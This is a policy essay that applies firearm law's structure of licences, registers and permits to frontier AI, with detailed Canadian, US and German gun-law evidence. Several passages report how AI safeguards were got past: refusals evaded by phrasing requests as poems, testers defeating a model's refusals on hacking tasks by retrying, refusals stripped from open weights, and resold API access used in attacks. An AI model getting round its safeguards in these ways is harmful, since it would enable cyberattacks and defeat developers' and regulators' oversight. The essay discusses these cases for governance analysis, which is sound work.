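# Person licences, model registration and activity permits: applying the structure of firearm law to frontier AI

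## The three layers and the AI terms needed to discuss them

Under firearm law in many countries, officials decide who may hold a gun, record which gun that person holds, and decide what the person may do with it, such as carrying it to a shooting range. People who worry about the most powerful AI systems have suggested parts of the same arrangement for AI: licences for the companies that build the systems, an official list of the systems, and separate permission for risky steps such as releasing one to the public.

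Driving offers an everyday comparison. A driver's licence shows that a person has passed a test and may drive. A vehicle registration links a specific car to the person responsible for it. Canada's firearms agency used this comparison to explain to gun owners why the country's Firearms Act required them to have two documents. The third decision is like the permission a haulier needs to carry an oversized load on a particular trip, even if the driver is good and the lorry is sound.

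A licence is permission attached to a person or organisation, which an authority gives after checking the holder. A register is an official list that ties an identified item to a responsible holder, and each entry in it is a registration. A permit is permission for one kind of activity, often with limits of place, purpose or time; Canadian firearm law calls it an authorization. Writers on AI policy use these words inconsistently. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes an "application licence" for developers who build on an already approved model, which is closer to a permit. The "licence" that comes with downloadable software is a set of copyright terms, granted without checking anybody.

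### Models, weights and copies

A frontier AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights step by step during training, and anyone who has the finished file and enough computing power can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, for example 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds danger to the definition, describing frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities that threaten public safety. The paper concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

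In March 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, researchers at Stanford University took LLaMA, a model from Meta, and trained it further on sample answers from a stronger OpenAI model, for less than $600. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes far less compute than the original training. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. It does not require the stronger model's weights, and in this case OpenAI's weights stayed inside the company. The result, Alpaca, was a derivative model, meaning a model made by altering another model's weights, whether through fine-tuning, merging or compression. Alpaca was less capable than the OpenAI model it imitated.

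The most common form of compression is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. This shrinks the file but largely preserves the model's abilities. The usual way to identify a file is by its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A quantised copy therefore has a new hash but much the same abilities, which makes it harder to identify a model by its file. A watermark is a mark that someone deliberately places in a model so that copies can be recognised. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, in its weights or behaviour, that can show descent from another model.

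A trace follows an item's records from its maker to the last recorded holder, as police forces do with guns. A know-your-customer check, which comes from banking, requires a supplier to verify who a customer is before serving them.

### What a holder of weights can do

Most people use frontier models through the providers' servers and never receive the weights. This is called hosted access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

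A company that hosts a model can still intervene once people are using it. It can watch for misuse, block particular requests, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. A person with the weights can run the model on a private machine or rented servers without sharing any data with the developer. NTIA (the US telecommunications agency) observes that this protects confidential information but also limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. The same person can fine-tune the model for any purpose, remove its refusals, copy the file and pass it on. Hosted customers can sometimes fine-tune as well, but the provider runs the job and can refuse it.

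Users can also get past the safeguards on hosted models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes users who overcame a chatbot's refusals by phrasing the request as a poem. The provider of a hosted model can then fix the safeguard. The developer of an open model loses that option on release, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers the loss permanent. Safeguards did little to hinder its testers on the open models examined for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (mid-2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. The institute also lists benefits of open weights: private hosting, a base to build on that no provider can change or withdraw, and safety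 research that requires access to the weights.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much control a host has over a model. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to two new models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to deny foreign nationals access to them, in the United States and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user. It then trained a new filter against the technique that had alarmed officials. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back for a set of US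 organisations that the government had approved. None of this would have been possible with an open-weight model, because copies would have kept running on whatever machines held them.

### Why access to weights became a policy question

This matters more because downloadable models trail closed ones by only months in AISI's hacking tests. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, became the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did not finish the attack, but it got as far as a closed model less than seven months older. On shorter hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI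 considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's leap.

Misuse outside the laboratory followed in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the agency attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software uses a hosted model, so these resellers sell hosted access to customers the provider never approved. A scheme that covered only weights would miss that trade. The agency added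 that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness.

A week later, two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, and the cyber agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the lag of four to seven months held for that result too, models of similar ability would be available for download during 2027. It is unclear whether governments will have rules for them by then. The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, August 2026).

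### Where the comparison with guns comes from

No published proposal appears to copy the whole firearm structure. The closest is *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?* (Lee, 2025), a short draft on an internet forum. Lee, then about to graduate from a university in Seoul, was responding to Meta's release of the LLaMA 3 weights, which he likened to handing out programmable weapons. He proposed national licensing of model use above a safety threshold, fingerprints that trace back to the developer, and hosted access instead of downloads. He did not propose a register of models or separate permits for training or fine-tuning. He also acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that the authorities can track a gun and revoke its owner's licence, but nobody can retract a model after release. Another forum proposal, *The AI Driver's Licence*, covers only person licences, which it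 would require for users of advanced AI. It cites a 2019 survey in which 84% of Americans supported a compulsory safety course for first-time gun buyers.

Other proposals have mostly treated person licences, model registration and activity permits separately, and based them on regimes other than gun law. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying frontier models, and perhaps for developing them, alongside registration and reporting duties meant to let regulators see what developers were doing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, published a plan for national registries of large generative models, with a threshold just above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes its templates for licensing from the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

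ControlAI comes closest to proposing tiered permits. One tier of its plan is a "compute licence", with know-your-customer duties, for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. That threshold is a speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A data centre exactly at the threshold would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the plan would also cover data centres much smaller than those that train frontier models.

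Opponents of gun control have also used the comparison to argue against AI regulation. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* opposes ControlAI's licensing plan, arguing that licensing fails for guns and will fail for AI in the same way. The article concedes that rules might work for a while, because a huge data centre is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But it argues that computing gets cheaper, and that 3D-printed guns have already shown that pressure on big manufacturers cannot contain a technology for good. *OSD 384*, a summer 2026 issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, objects on principle. It holds that the Second Amendment, the US constitutional right to bear arms, embodies the idea that many people should have dangerous technology, and that people should think about the right to create, sell, buy and possess AI in the same way.

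David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute drew the opposite lesson that July. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he compared the push for near-unrestricted access to frontier models with giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. Wroe and the newsletter disagree about how widely dangerous tools should spread, and a study of how gun registers work will not settle that. Evidence can bear on the claim about cheap computing, however, because it is a prediction.

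### What each layer needs in order to work

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines four possible analogues for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. It compares them on four features: whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they have both civilian and military uses, whether developing them takes great resources, and whether there are physical assets that someone can control. Nuclear technology has all four features, while encryption has only the first two. The study leaves out firearms, but its method extends to them easily.

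Guns pose risks, have both military and civilian uses, and can be made in a modest workshop. On this grid they resemble encryption, except that they are physical objects, and a gun register records those objects. Frontier AI is a mixed case because training takes great resources and large numbers of physical chips, but the resulting weights are as immaterial as encryption software.

The study's discouraging case is encryption, where US export controls eventually failed to stop the spread of cryptographic methods and programs, and free-speech law made the legal basis for such controls doubtful. Even with nuclear weapons, where governments guarded the secrets closely, efforts against proliferation concentrated on fissile material, test explosions and delivery systems. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution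 of software or model weights. He considers such controls often necessary but seldom sufficient. He also makes a conditional version of the gun-rights writer's prediction, that control of the physical assets may stop working if people can one day easily create dangerous models on general-purpose hardware.

Comparisons of this kind can identify which feature of a technology made a control effective, but they don't show that AI has that feature. As Vermeer puts it, "AI is like all these examples, and none of them". It is therefore useful to ask what each layer of firearm law relies on, and then check whether AI has it.

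| Layer | What it needs | With a gun | With a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (who) | An identifiable holder | A named person whom police can check and visit | Clear for a large developer; doubtful for an anonymous downloader |
| Register (which item) | A countable item | One object, in one place at a time | A file that anyone who has it can copy or alter |
| Permit (which activity) | A visible activity | A sale through a dealer, a visit to a range | Large training runs occupy data centres; private use of downloaded weights may leave no outside record |

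A model can meet one of these needs and fail another. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic controlled the item and could monitor the servers where the activity took place, but it could not identify the holders in the way the order required because it did not know its users' nationality. Meta had the opposite problem in February 2023. It knew who its recipients were because it gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week copies were on several public websites.

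## How firearm law separates the owner, the weapon and the activity

Canada uses all three instruments in one statute, which shows how they depend on one another. Section 91 of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015) makes it an offence to possess a gun without a suitable licence, and the more dangerous kinds of gun also require a registration certificate. Justice Canada's *Firearms Act* (1995) sets out how people obtain these documents, which serve as exceptions to a default ban on possession.

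Each province normally has one chief firearms officer, who issues licences and most authorizations (permits). The Registrar of Firearms, a federal official, issues certificates and keeps the register. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, administers the system and reports on it every year.

### Three classes of gun

Canadian law sorts guns into three classes by danger, and the more dangerous classes require more paperwork. Non-restricted guns are typically ordinary rifles and shotguns. The RCMP's *2025 Commissioner of Firearms Report* (2026) describes restricted guns as mostly handguns. Prohibited guns include automatic weapons, certain handguns, many newer semi-automatic rifles and any model the government bans by regulation.

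The owner of an ordinary hunting rifle needs a licence but no certificate and no authorization to move it. Parliament abolished the register of such guns in 2012, and the Act now rules out any reading that would permit officials to bring it back. At each sale, the seller must still obtain a reference number from the Registrar, who issues one only after confirming that the buyer holds a valid licence and remains eligible for it. The Registrar records both parties' licence numbers but no information about the gun. In 2025 sellers requested 421,022 of these numbers, and the Registrar issued all but 3,274.

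A shop that sells the rifle must also record the make, model and any serial number next to the buyer's licence number, and keep that entry for at least 20 years. A record linking the rifle to its first buyer therefore usually exists, but it is in the shop's books, not in a government database.

Restricted guns require all three instruments: a licence for that class, a certificate for the particular gun, and permission to transport it. For prohibited guns, the Act also limits who may apply. An individual generally qualifies only if they owned a gun of the same category when the government banned it and have continuously held a certificate for one since.

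Most owners need only the licence. The RCMP counted 2,473,661 licence holders at the end of 2025. About two-thirds of them, 1,626,754, could own only non-restricted guns. Another 794,768 could own restricted guns and 37,155 could own prohibited ones. The remaining 14,984 were minors with a licence to borrow. The register held 1,088,514 restricted guns and 164,496 prohibited ones, a total of 1,253,010.

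### The licence

The central test is in section 5 of the Act. A person is ineligible if it is desirable, for that person's safety or anyone else's, that they not possess a gun. The officer must consider convictions for violence and certain drug offences, treatment for a mental illness associated with violence, threatening behaviour (online or in person) and past court orders to stay away from someone. The officer must also consider any other reason to think the person poses a risk of harm, which leaves wide discretion. To investigate, the officer may interview neighbours, social workers, colleagues, and current and former partners.

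Other rules are less flexible. A court order that prohibits someone from possessing guns normally rules them out, and 549,832 people were under such a prohibition at the end of 2025. Since 4 April 2025, a conviction for violence against a partner or family member also disqualifies an applicant (Canada Gazette, *Order Fixing April 4, 2025*, 2025). Under a narrow exception, an officer can give a conditional licence to people who hunt or trap to feed themselves or their families (Government of Canada, 2025). Applicants must also pass a safety course, and a second course if they want restricted guns.

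Officers issued or renewed about 490,000 licences in 2025 and refused 1,353 applications. It is hard to judge the entry checks from the number of refusals, because people who expect to fail may never apply. Officers also revoked 5,263 licences, almost four times the number of applications they refused and up from 3,096 revocations in 2021, although courts may since have reversed some of those decisions. They could revoke these licences because screening continues for as long as a licence lasts. According to the RCMP, chief firearms officers received an average of 185 notifications a day about possible problems. A scheme that checked holders only once would miss most of these cases.

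Businesses need licences too, and this part of the Act is the most relevant to AI developers, which are nearly always organisations. People with a specified relationship to the business must normally pass the same safety test as an individual applicant. Employees who handle guns must hold personal licences, with a few exceptions for museums. A business needs a separate licence for each place where it operates, and each licence lists every activity it covers. Most business licences last no more than three years, while an adult's personal licence lasts about five.

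### The registration certificate

Under section 13, nobody can hold a certificate for a gun without a licence for that kind of gun. Under section 14, the Registrar may issue a certificate only if the gun itself bears a serial number that distinguishes it from others or has been described in the way regulations require. Section 16 allows one holder per certificate, except for some old certificates that already named more than one person. Together these rules tie one identifiable gun to one person who has passed the checks. Guns that belong to the government or the police get no certificate, but the Registrar keeps a separate record of guns that police officers and other public officials use at work.

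A certificate has no renewal date. It ends when the holder no longer owns the gun, the gun is no longer a firearm, or a change in the law moves the gun to another class. In the last case, the owner loses the certificate without having done anything. The government banned more models in December 2024 and March 2025, and used amnesty orders to protect their owners from prosecution while they complied. In October 2025 it extended that protection to 30 October 2026.

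For some prohibited guns, the licence also depends on the certificate. A person can hold a licence for an old automatic weapon only if they have held a certificate for one continuously since the Act's licensing rules began. If the certificate lapses, they lose their eligibility for the licence and cannot regain it by applying again.

The Registrar refused three registration applications in 2025 and revoked 9,529 certificates. The low number of refusals makes sense because the buyer must hold the right licence and the chief firearms officer must approve the transfer before an application reaches the Registrar, which leaves few grounds for refusal.

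Canada has also used the certificate to stop most individuals from acquiring handguns. Section 12.2 of the Act forbids the Registrar to issue a handgun certificate to an individual. Existing owners keep their certificates, but a sale requires a new certificate in the buyer's name, so they can no longer sell to most other individuals. People with an authorization to carry a handgun are exempt, as are athletes and coaches in Olympic or Paralympic shooting events, who must supply a letter from their sport's governing body every year. The number of restricted guns on the register fell from 1,126,751 in 2023 to 1,088,514 in 2025. The handgun rule is a likely cause, though bans that move guns into another class would also lower the count.

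### Authorizations to transport, carry, import and export

Section 17 confines an individual's restricted or prohibited gun to the home address in the register, or to another place that a chief firearms officer has approved. Taking it anywhere else requires an authorization. An authorization to transport covers a particular gun, travelling between specified places, for a good and sufficient reason such as target practice, repair or moving house. Under Justice Canada's *Authorizations to Transport Restricted Firearms and Prohibited Firearms Regulations* (1998), one document can cover several guns and must include details such as the make, model and serial number.

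An authorization to carry is much harder to justify. The Canadian border agency (CBSA, 2022) describes it as permission to have a restricted gun, or certain older handguns, on one's person for lawful work or to protect life. It lasts at most two years and applies only within a set area. According to Public Safety Canada, decisions on protection-of-life cases have been centralised since October 2024 under the Commissioner of Firearms, who also heads the RCMP.

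The import and export part of the scheme is incomplete. The Act still defines authorizations to import and to export, but the definitions refer to sections that Parliament repealed in 2008 before they took effect. An export permit under a separate trade law can count as an authorization to export if regulations provide for it. A non-resident adult who brings in a gun declares it at the border and, if it is restricted, shows an authorization to transport it. Once a customs officer confirms the declaration, it serves as both licence and certificate for up to 60 days. Residents must show a licence to bring in ammunition, magazines or gun parts.

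Chief firearms officers issued 28,052 authorizations to transport in 2025. The RCMP lists reasons for only 2,027 of them, and just over half of those were for trips to a gunsmith. The total is small compared with the 1.25 million registered guns because owners no longer have to apply separately for the most common trip, to a shooting range.

### One target shooter and one restricted rifle

Suppose a target shooter in British Columbia wants a rifle with a folding stock. The rifle is restricted because it can still fire when folded to less than 660 millimetres. She passes the general safety course and then the restricted one, and applies for a possession and acquisition licence. People's Law School's *Firearms and the Firearms Act*, a guide for the province's residents, lists a fee of $83.40 for a restricted licence and a minimum wait of 28 days. In the meantime, the police run background checks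 and may call her partner, her former partners and her references. If her application is approved, the first document she receives is a licence that names the classes of gun she may own but no particular rifle.

She then finds a used rifle already on the register. The seller informs the Registrar and the chief firearms officer. The officer confirms that she holds the licence and remains eligible for it, asks what she wants the rifle for, and decides whether this rifle suits that purpose. Target shooting is one of the few purposes the Act accepts, along with collecting, work and protecting life. If the officer approves, the Registrar issues the second document, a certificate in her name, free of charge, and can cancel the seller's certificate. A restricted rifle new to Canada would also need an inspection by an approved verifier.

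The third permission requires no application. Once the officer has approved the transfer for target shooting, the law requires that she be authorized to bring the rifle home and to take it to and from every approved club and range in her province. British Columbia had 140 range facilities at the end of 2025. This authorization is a condition printed on or attached to her licence, so for an ordinary trip to the range she has three permissions but only two documents. She has to apply for a separate authorization to take the rifle to a gunsmith if the folding stock breaks, or to a competition in Alberta.

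A licensed owner can let an unlicensed friend fire her rifle at the range if she supervises directly. Before lending the rifle for the friend to take away, she must have good reason to believe that the friend holds the right licence, and she must hand over the certificate with the gun. Hosted access to an AI model resembles the supervised case, because the provider can still step in.

The permissions fail in different ways when one of them ends:

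| What ends | Effect on her other documents | Effect on the rifle |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for the gunsmith | None | It can stay at home or go to approved ranges |
| Certificate | The licence stands, but the permission to transport has no lawful gun to cover | She can no longer lawfully keep it |
| Licence | The range permission ends with it, and she is no longer eligible for the certificate | She can no longer lawfully keep it or any other gun |
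| Ownership, because she sells the rifle | The certificate ends and the licence stands | The buyer needs a licence and a new certificate |

Problems usually spread from the licence to the other documents, but they can also spread the other way. If an owner breaks a condition of an authorization, she commits an offence that carries up to two years in prison, and the officer may revoke her licence. When she renews her licence, the officer must decide whether she still uses the rifle for a permitted purpose. If the officer decides she does not, the Registrar must revoke the certificate, even if her record is clean.

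If the officer revokes her licence, she has 24 hours, or longer if the officer allows it, to hand over her guns without risking prosecution for possessing them. She has 30 days to ask a provincial judge to review the decision, but she must surrender the guns first and then convince the judge that the revocation was unjustified.

Forgetting to renew has milder consequences. The licence continues for six months, during which she may keep the rifle but not fire it, and her standing permission to take it to the range lapses. In 2025, 58,464 licences held by people with registered guns expired, and 54,227 in that group were renewed, according to RCMP figures. Staff telephone late owners during the six months and again after they end, which they can do because the register shows which expired licences have guns attached.

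### Suspending a licence for 30 days

Since 7 March 2025, Canada has had a measure short of revoking a licence, often called a yellow flag law (Canada Gazette, *Order Fixing March 7, 2025*, 2025). A chief firearms officer who has reasonable grounds to suspect that a licence holder is no longer eligible must suspend the person's permission to use, acquire and import guns for up to 30 days. The information can come from anyone, including a doctor, nurse or psychologist. Section 69.1 makes suspension a duty, although the RCMP describes it as something officers may do.

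The officer must give the holder written reasons, leaving out anything that could endanger someone, and must lift the suspension early if the grounds for it no longer exist. A holder who uses or buys a gun during the suspension can lose the licence altogether. Holders have less protection in a suspension than in a revocation, because section 74 of the Act allows people to take licence refusals and revocations to a provincial judge but does not mention suspensions.

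During a suspension, which can last up to 30 days, the licence holder still has their guns at home, even though the officer suspects they are unfit to own them. The suspension works only if they obey it. An AI developer with a suspended licence would be in much the same position, because the weights would still be on its servers.

Parliament judged this too weak for domestic violence. An officer with reasonable grounds to suspect that a licence holder may have committed domestic violence or stalking must revoke the licence within 24 hours. Officers cited suspected domestic violence or stalking in 1,146 of the 2025 revocations. Under the Act, a licence is also meant to be revoked automatically when its holder becomes subject to a protection order, but that rule still had no effect in May 2026. It applies only to orders made after a legal definition of "protection order" comes into force, which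 had not yet happened.

### The United States: licensed sellers and a register for a few weapons

The main federal gun licence in the United States, under the Gun Control Act of 1968, is for businesses that make, import or deal in guns. A person buying an ordinary rifle or handgun does not need one. The buyer fills in a form, and the dealer requests a background check and keeps the record of the sale. Federal law bars certain people, such as those with felony convictions, from having guns. But an owner who is not in the business of selling guns can generally sell to another resident of the same state without a federal background check, unless state law requires one.

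In 1986 Congress also barred new federal regulations that would move the dealers' records into a government facility or set up a system for registering guns, gun owners or gun sales (18 U.S.C. 926(a)). Congress could still create a register by statute, and states can have their own, as Hawaii does.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers a small group of weapons, including machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and explosive devices such as grenades. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) keeps a central register of these weapons and must approve each transfer in advance, after checking the buyer's fingerprints. The owner of a registered machine gun also needs ATF's permission to take it across a state line. The United States therefore regulates its most dangerous legal weapons much as Canada does, by checking the person, registering the weapon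 and requiring a permit to transport it.

In 1986, Congress barred private citizens from owning any machine gun that was not lawfully possessed before May of that year. This resembles Canada's handgun rule, except that Americans can still sell the older registered guns to one another with federal approval. States set most of the rules on carrying a handgun in public, and more than half let most adults carry one concealed without a permit.

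In a version of this design for AI, regulators would license the companies that distribute models, require them to check their customers and keep the records, and reserve a central register for the few most dangerous systems. The design is cheaper than licensing every user, but regulators lose track of an item once it is privately transferred.

### Germany: a possession card and a carry permit

Germany combines the functions of Canada's licence and certificate in one document. Under its Weapons Act, the *Waffengesetz*, a gun owner normally needs a possession card, the *Waffenbesitzkarte*, on which the authority also lists the owner's guns. To get the card, an applicant must be reliable and personally suitable, show knowledge of guns, and prove a need for the weapon. A sport shooter generally proves need through a recognised shooting association and a year of regular practice. Since 2013,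 a national weapons register has brought the local authorities' records together.

The card does not allow the owner to carry a loaded gun in public. That takes a separate permit, the *Waffenschein*, which covers particular guns and lasts at most three years before renewal. An applicant who wants it for self-protection has to show that they face a much greater danger of attack than the general public and that a gun would reduce that danger, which few private citizens can do.

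A German target shooter needs no carry permit to take a gun to the range as long as it is neither ready to fire nor within easy reach, for instance unloaded in a locked case. Canada attaches the same permission to the individual's licence, where an officer can see it and revocation can end it. The German exemption requires no work from officials, but it leaves no record that the gun was moved.

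## What licences, registers and serial numbers have achieved for firearms

The United States has no national register of ordinary guns, so police who recover one send a description of it to ATF's National Tracing Center. Staff there reconstruct the gun's sale from the records of the businesses that handled it. The centre processed nearly 655,000 tracing requests in fiscal year 2025, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet*.

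### From the recovered gun to its first buyer

The police give the maker, model, calibre and serial number, and the importer if the gun came from abroad. Staff at the centre first check that the description fits a real product. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) reports that about 30% of guns are misidentified at this point, though staff can correct most of the errors. Staff then search the data ATF already holds, such as earlier traces, theft reports, and reports of customers who bought two or more handguns within five business days.

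If nothing matches, they contact the maker or importer, who looks up the serial number and names the wholesaler that received the gun. The wholesaler names the dealer, and the dealer finds the form the buyer filled in. Each business has 24 hours to answer. On average, a successful trace involves 3.5 licensed businesses, and the centre takes 9.3 days to process a request, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center (NTC) Trace Request*, a 2025 filing.

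Many dealers have closed by the time a gun they sold is traced. Dealers who go out of business must send their sales records to ATF, which scans them but may not spend money on combining dealers' records into a central database. In 2021 ATF received 65 million pages and had a backlog of 47 million. Even so, staff relied on closed dealers' records to complete 46% of the trace requests they received in 2022 and 2023.

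### What a completed trace proves

By ATF's looser measure of success, a trace is complete once staff have confirmed the maker or importer, and 84% of requests in 2021 met that standard. The stricter measure requires staff to name a buyer, which they did for 411,207 of the 515,121 guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023 and submitted for tracing. That is 79.8%, up from 74.7% in 2017. These are the latest figures in ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, published in January 2025.

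The buyer is often not the person the police are looking for. Among guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, the buyer was the person found with the gun in only 12.8% of cases and a different person in 55.8%. In the remaining 31.4%, police had not linked anyone to the gun. For guns recovered in 2023, the median time since the last known sale by a dealer was 2.9 years, long enough for a gun to change hands.

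The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, describes the murder of Darien Richardson, who was shot in her bed in Portland, Maine, in 2010. A month later, police recovered the gun at the scene of another killing. They traced it to its first buyer, who had sold it without recording the new owner, so the trace ended there. When The Trace published its account in 2016, only 15 states required records of private sales that ATF could use. A trace can sometimes reach a later owner if the gun has passed through a dealer again.

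A completed trace therefore shows which dealer sold the gun, to whom and when. It gives detectives somebody to interview, but it is not evidence that the buyer fired the gun, or even that they broke the law by parting with it. A register of AI models would have the same gap if it recorded only the first organisation to receive the weights.

Traces are also useful when investigators look at many of them together, even if none identifies a gunman. A gun that turns up at a crime scene within three years of its sale may be a sign of trafficking, and a shop that appears in many traces deserves an inspection. The Trace cites a study of a gun shop near Milwaukee that had sold more than half of the crime guns recovered in the city. In 1999, the trace records led the shop to stop selling certain models popular with criminals, and the flow of newly trafficked guns into Milwaukee then fell by 44%.

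Criminals can also file off a serial number, but only 9,362 trace requests in 2021, or 1.7%, concerned guns with erased or altered numbers. Specialists still traced 23% of these guns. Invalid or incomplete descriptions stopped 48,164 traces that year.

### Studies of licensing and registration

Because states have different gun laws, researchers can compare places that license buyers, register guns, do both or do neither. In *Relationship Between Licensing, Registration, and Other Gun Sales Laws*, Webster, Vernick and Hepburn (2001) used trace data to measure what share of a city's crime guns had first been sold by a dealer in the same state. That share should be high if criminals can easily get guns from local shops, directly or through a friend with a clean record, and lower if local supply is tight and more of the guns come from other states.

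Webster and colleagues used crime-gun traces from 25 cities. In-state dealers had sold an average of 84.2% of the crime guns in cities with neither licensing nor registration, 72.7% in cities with one of the two, and 33.7% in cities with both. Webster told Time magazine that there was "only marginal benefit to having one restriction". A plausible explanation is that a licence check stops buyers with a criminal record, while registration discourages approved buyers from passing guns on, because police can trace the guns to them.

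The comparison has serious limits. Only five cities had both laws, and they were in states with other strict gun laws. The study compared cities over one period, so it could not show what happened when a state introduced either law. The group with one law also mixed states that only licensed buyers with states that only registered guns. Most important, the study measured where crime guns came from, not how much crime people committed with them. Webster expected the cost and trouble of finding an out-of-state trafficker to reduce gun crime, but the study did not test this.

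Later research has concentrated on licensing. Several states require a "permit to purchase", which counts as a licence here because the state checks the buyer before any sale. Connecticut introduced one for handguns in 1995, with a background check and a safety course. To estimate its effect, Rudolph and colleagues (2015) used data from 1984 to 2005 to build a "synthetic" Connecticut from 39 states without similar laws, weighted so that their combined gun homicide rate tracked Connecticut's before the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, reports a 40% reduction in the gun homicide rate relative to the synthetic state. A second method, which compared changes in Connecticut with changes elsewhere without this weighting, produced a smaller reduction.

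The main weakness is that the estimate depends on the synthetic state, which was weighted mostly towards Rhode Island. A few unusual years there could change the estimate considerably. When McCourt and colleagues (2020) extended the data to 2017, the estimated reduction fell to 28%.

Missouri did the reverse and abolished its handgun permit in 2007. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) compared the state with the rest of the country and estimated that the repeal raised the gun homicide rate by 23% up to 2010, with no matching change in homicides by other means. McCourt and colleagues used a synthetic Missouri built from other states' data, covered a longer period, and estimated a 47% rise. The size of the estimate therefore depends heavily on the method. The bill that ended the permit also widened the right to use deadly force against intruders, so it is harder to attribute the whole rise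 to the permit's repeal.

*Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* examines whether the same repeal was associated with suicides among young people. Its comparison is less convincing because the rate of suicides without guns among young adults in Missouri was already above the synthetic state's in 2006, a year before the repeal, so something other than the repeal was affecting suicides there.

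*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers many states from 1976 to 2022 and compares two ways of checking every buyer. State permit requirements were associated with an 18.3% lower gun homicide rate and a 15.4% lower overall homicide rate. Laws that only required a background check at the point of sale were not associated with any reduction. States choose their own laws, so part of the difference may come from other things the permit states did. The result is relevant to AI proposals that rely on know-your-customer checks, because a cloud company's check on a customer before a sale is more like a dealer's background check than a permit.

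The fifth edition of RAND's review of gun policy research (RAND, 2026) draws on 207 studies of 18 types of policy, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND reported more confidence than before that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but it rates the evidence as "limited", which is below "moderate" and "supportive", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

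The evidence for registration is weaker. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) accompanied an edition that found the evidence on registration inconclusive. According to The Community Guide's *Violence*, a US public health task force found "insufficient evidence" either way on registration and owner licensing together, in a review that is now inactive. Researchers have not been able to measure an effect, but this does not mean that registers fail.

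### Canada's register of rifles and shotguns

Canada tried to license every gun owner and register every gun, including ordinary hunting rifles. In the mid-1990s the Department of Justice estimated that this would cost C$119 million over five years and bring in C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) reported that the department now expected to spend more than C$1 billion by 2004–05 and collect C$140 million in fees.

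Planners expected errors or omissions in 20% of licence applications and 40% of registration applications, but about 90% of the two combined had them. Staff had to process about 85% of registration applications by hand. Five provinces declined to run the scheme, so the federal government had to run it there. The department started building the computer system before the rules were final, and had ordered more than 1,000 changes to it by 1999. Even a small change to a form could take three to six months and cost millions.

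The register had two purposes, which caused part of the trouble. Officials wanted enough detail about each gun to help criminal investigations, far more than they needed to administer the scheme. The extra questions confused owners and produced more errors. The department later shortened the form and told staff to concentrate on correctly classifying guns that might be restricted or prohibited.

The billion dollars covered licensing as well as the register, though people often describe it as the cost of the register alone. The department originally estimated that it would cost $5.50 to process a licence and $4.60 to process a registration. By 1996 it had raised those estimates to $23.75 for a licence and $16.28 for an owner's first gun. At those rates, licensing all 2.46 million estimated owners would have cost about $58 million, and registering all 7.9 million estimated guns about $129 million.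 The total is less than a fifth of the forecast, so routine processing explains little of the overrun. Computer systems, advertising and the costs of running the scheme in reluctant provinces must account for much of the rest.

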